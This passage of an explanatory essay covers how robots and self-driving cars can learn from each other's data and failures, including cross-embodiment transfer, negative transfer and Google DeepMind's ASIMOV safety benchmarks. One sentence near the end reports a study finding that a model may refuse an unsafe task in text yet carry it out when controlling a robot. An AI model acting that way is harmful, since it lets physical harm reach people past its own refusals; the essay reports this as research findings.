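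A company can estimate d without labels by training a model to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily the model does this, the more the settings differ. But training it requires the other company's images, and companies guard their images closely. Calculating λ also requires labeled examples from both settings.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, treats the formula as an analogy for robots, not a guarantee. A robot's mistake changes what its cameras record next, so errors can build up. The formula also assumes that both machines have the same inputs and outputs, but a car controls its steering while a robot arm controls its joints.

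Another problem for safety is that the formula covers average error. If a person steps out in 1 of every 10,000 images, a model could miss every one of these people and still have an error of 0.01 percent.

### The same model, then another company's car

Lessons transfer most easily between machines of the same model. The policy that 96 robots learned for packing phones also worked on two robots that had supplied no data. The main difference between such machines is usually their surroundings. In research described by He and Xu, robots coped better with new places as the number of different rooms and objects in their training data grew, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough varied data in an afternoon for the robots to succeed about 90 percent of the time in new places.

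Those were recordings of successes. If the same is true of failures, a fleet would learn more from ten records of hidden cyclists on ten different streets than from ten records at one driveway.

The experiment by Seyam and colleagues gives a rough, partial indication of how much one company's failure data might help another company's car. Scenes designed to make one planner crash gave a different planner a little over a third of the benefit it got from scenes designed for its own weaknesses.

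Both planners drove in the same simulator, whereas two real companies would also have different sensors and brakes. But companies sometimes share a weakness because they made the same design choice. In 2016, for example, carmakers hadn't designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic. A company that shares a weakness needs only a description of another company's crash to know that it has a problem.

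### Another robot body

Researchers have studied transfer between robot bodies much more directly, because laboratories publish their recordings. The best-known collection, Open X-Embodiment (2023), combines data from 22 robots at 21 institutions and covers 527 skills. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy trained on the combined data beat the original methods in four of the five settings that had little data of their own. In settings with a lot of data, it did no better than a policy trained for that robot. Likewise, small fleets would expect to gain more than large ones from pooling crash records.

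By 2025, some skills transferred between robots without extra demonstrations. The Robot Report describes tests in which Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 performed tasks on a humanoid and a two-armed robot after learning them only on ALOHA 2, a different two-armed robot.

Transfer between robots has improved still further, though unevenly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newest on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and sensors. The same announcement calls moving skills between bodies "incredibly difficult" for most robots. Google DeepMind (2026) lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the on-device model's limitations.

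*Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed for robots that handle objects, because adding other robots' data often works little better than training on the target robot's data alone.

The kind of data a team adds seems to matter more than the amount. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that paired demonstrations, in which different robots do corresponding things in corresponding scenes, helped more than adding variety, especially between robots with different shapes. He and Xu report that reorganizing existing data this way improved transfer on real robots by 22.5 percent. Pairs are harder to get for failures, because if one company's arm drops a cup, someone would have to make another company's arm drop one in a matching scene.

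Navigation skills carry over between machines more easily than skills for handling objects. A navigation policy that He and Xu describe was trained on six kinds of machine, including wheeled robots, a four-legged one and a flying one, and then worked on robots that weren't in its training data. The policy only chooses where to go next, and each robot's own controller works out how to get there. Robotaxis and delivery robots could each separate these two tasks in the same way. If so, a lesson about where to wait until the view past a van is clear might transfer more easily than one about how to grip a cup, though these experiments didn't test this with lessons from failures.

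Borrowed data can also make a robot perform worse than if it had trained only on its own data, which researchers call negative transfer. This can happen when the sources in a training set are narrow and very different from one another, because a policy may take a shortcut and learn to recognize which source an image came from without learning the task.

Crash data would be especially prone to this. Suppose a company trains on its own ordinary driving and a rival's crashes, and the rival's cameras have a slight blue tint. The policy could learn to brake whenever the image is blue. The company's own cameras have no tint, so on its cars the policy would fail to brake for a hidden cyclist. Rebuilding the crashes in a simulator with the company's own cameras would remove the tint, which is another reason to share scenarios instead of recordings. The company would also need to rebuild some ordinary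 drives in the simulator, or the policy might learn to brake whenever a scene looks simulated.

He and Xu also graded how well 185 papers supported their main claim about transfer. Of the 31 papers on transfer between robot bodies, 27 made a comparison in which only the transferred material differed. Only one of those also reported how many trials it ran and how much the results varied. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. The 31 papers are therefore fair evidence that skills can transfer between robot bodies, but weak evidence of exactly how much the transfer helps.

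### Whether one robot can learn from another's failures

In most of the results above, one robot gains skills from another's successful demonstrations. A robot can gain skills this way without learning to avoid any particular mistake, so Open X-Embodiment's success doesn't show that pooling failures from 22 robots would make a 23rd more reliable.

Santhosh and colleagues generated videos to train their failure detector by transferring failures to new scenes, but not to new robot bodies. Of the 75 clips they kept, 69 reproduced the intended failure and six showed a different one. Both recordings had to represent the robot's motion in the same way, and the team checked that the robots and objects were compatible.

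A common file format wouldn't solve this problem. Ye and colleagues converted more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings into one format to make them easier to use, but they distinguish this from making the robots' actions equivalent. A command logged as "joint 3, 10 degrees" on one robot could send another robot's arm into the table. Ye and colleagues list aligning actions across robot bodies as an open challenge, and a shared failure library would have to deal with it.

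*Latent Policy Steering* (2026) describes a method that might help. A model first learns from several robots how a camera's view changes when something moves. Engineers then train it further on the target robot's own actions, and it helps that robot choose between possible movements. Failures could be useful in the first step, because a cup that slips out of a gripper falls in much the same way whichever company made the arm. This is an inference from how the method works, and the experiment did not show it.

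A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether one robot arm's failures help train another. Researchers could record one arm dropping cups, then train two copies of a different arm's policy, giving one copy the drops and the other the same number of the first arm's successful grasps. If the copy given the drops then dropped fewer cups than the other copy, the failure data would have transferred.

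### From the emergency room to the robot

Google DeepMind has tried a much more distant transfer, from hospital patients to robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether AI models recognize unsafe or undesirable actions. One part draws on injury reports that a US system collects from about 100 hospitals. The narratives are even shorter than most crash reports. One records only that a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs.

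Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote situations based on 338,265 injuries in the 2023 data, from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby. It then wrote actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one situation, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the action is to forget the guard. The model being tested has to judge whether the action is undesirable. The researchers rebalanced the types of injury so that the most common ones wouldn't dominate. They also used a language model to make questions harder by adding a detail that should reverse the right answer.

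Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both matched people's answers about 90 percent of the time. When Gemini's instructions included six written rules, its score rose from 89.7 to 94.7 percent without retraining. A language model had written the rules from pictures of ordinary homes and offices that software had edited to look dangerous, without using the injury reports behind the test questions. Rules from one source therefore helped with hazards from another, but people had labeled only 163 of the test questions, so the gain amounts to about eight answers.

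The later version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds generated videos and a test of whether models respect a robot's physical limits. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues argue in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) that waiting for reports of robot-caused accidents would provide too little data and harm too many people. This applies the rare-hazard argument for sharing to a whole industry that has had hardly any accidents yet.

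| What the best models of September 2025 had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likeliest injury in a written situation | 92% correct, on average for three models |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury in a video | 0.75 seconds off on average, for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that a robot could handle within its stated limits | Broke the limits in 39% of cases at best |

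The models were best at recognizing danger in text and worse at deciding what to do about it. An error of 0.75 seconds matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a child running at 3 meters a second covers more than 2 meters in that time.

Jindal and colleagues then retrained a Gemini model for robots on 200 images with stated limits, such as a maximum weight. It broke the limits less often than any of the other major models they compared. But the training data didn't come from injury reports, and the model produced points on a picture instead of movements.

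Newer models are better at these tests. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 identified injury risks more accurately than the company's general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6 percent in text and 10 percent in video, according to *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026).

In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced another version, ASIMOV-Agentic. The company's *Evals* describes it as a test of whether a model refuses tasks that break a robot's limits, stops the robot in an emergency, blocks tasks the robot can't do, and asks people for help when something is unclear. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) classifies part of it as a test of stop-or-continue decisions. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's latest reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear.

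All of this tests judgment more than control. A model may correctly classify handing hot coffee to a child as unsafe, while the separate model that moves the robot's arm can't stop the arm smoothly when the child runs up. The hospital record might contain the child's age and the type of burn, but not how fast the cup was moving or how hard someone gripped it, so engineers can't reconstruct the accident and train a controller on it, as they can with a well-documented car crash.

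*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that a model may refuse an unsafe task in text but carry it out when controlling a robot. However, four leading models in *Inspect Robots* (2026) still refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials.

### Drones, ships and surgical robots

In principle, engineers could build simulations from incident reports in other sectors, as they do from car crashes. An investigator's report on a collision at sea may include both ships' tracks and speeds, which are most of the data needed to simulate the collision.

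In He and Xu's examples from aerial, underwater and surgical machines, researchers trained controllers in simulation, but with data other than incident reports. In drone racing, engineers corrected a simulator with recordings of real flights, then trained a policy in it that beat human world champions. For underwater vehicles, a controller trained in a simulator with randomly varied conditions worked on a real vehicle. A research version of the da Vinci surgical robot learned to smooth fabric from simulated demonstrations and reached 83 to 95 percent coverage in 180 real trials. He and Xu chose a few examples from each field, so we can't tell from them how often researchers start from incident reports.

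What engineers can learn from an incident report probably depends on the machine. A drone's flight log might show that one motor lost power, and engineers could reproduce that fault in a simulator. The lesson might even help other drones. He and Xu point out that drones can share a simple set of commands, which makes policies easier to reuse, and they describe one policy that adapts to physically different four-rotor drones.

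Lessons from failures are harder to transfer between ships. An encounter between two ships is easy to describe, so another operator could test its own controller on it. But how a ship responds depends on its size, its load and the current, so steering learned on one ship could be wrong for another.

Surgical robots have the most public failure reports but perhaps the least to gain from retraining on them, since most of the reports concern hardware. Tissue is also difficult to simulate. He and Xu describe a robot that learned to handle cloth in simulation, then succeeded about 90 percent of the time on the easiest real task but only 40 to 47 percent on harder ones. A simulated reconstruction of torn tissue may be similarly inaccurate and train a robot to respond incorrectly.

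### What another company can use

The more a piece of information depends on one machine's body, the less it helps anyone else. Some of the judgments below rest on experiments and others are inferences:

| What a company could share | Who could probably use it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | Other sectors | ASIMOV shows that injury reports can become safety questions for robots. That this prevents accidents is an inference |
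| Ideas for tests | Makers of similar machines | Waymo tested its software on human drivers' crashes. Use in other sectors is an inference |
| Methods of investigation | Other sectors | US carmakers adopted aviation's pooled analysis. That this makes cars safer is an inference |
| Demonstrations of a task | Makers of other robots, usually after some training on the new robot | Experiments on real robots |
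| Sensor recordings | The same model, or others after conversion | Experiments, mostly with successes. The same limits for failures are an inference |
| Learned corrections | The same model | Experiments with robots and driving planners. For different sectors, it is an inference |

He and Xu report that, in simulation, camera position strongly affected whether policies transferred. Converting sensor recordings can help: one team used software to repaint recordings as if a different robot had made them from a different viewpoint, which raised success by up to 30 percent. Repainting can't add what the original camera missed, though. If a robotaxi's roof camera never caught a cyclist's feet under a van, engineers can't recover the view a delivery robot's knee-high camera would have had.

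Learned corrections are harder to convert because they depend on the body they were learned on. *Efficient Transfer Learning for Neural Whole-Body Control Across Humanoid Embodiments* (2026) reports that differences between two humanoids' bodies interacted with the controller's learned corrections. Its results favor matching the two robots' joint responses before any further training.

The same problem would arise with the parked van. With firm braking, a car going 20 miles an hour needs about 19 feet to stop, while a delivery robot going 4 miles an hour needs less than 2. A car might learn to start slowing 19 feet before the end of the van, which is right for its own speed and brakes. If the robot copied that behavior, it would slow down needlessly at every van, and a car that copied the robot would brake far too late. Both makers could still use the warning that a cyclist may be behind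 the van, and each could work out its own braking distance.
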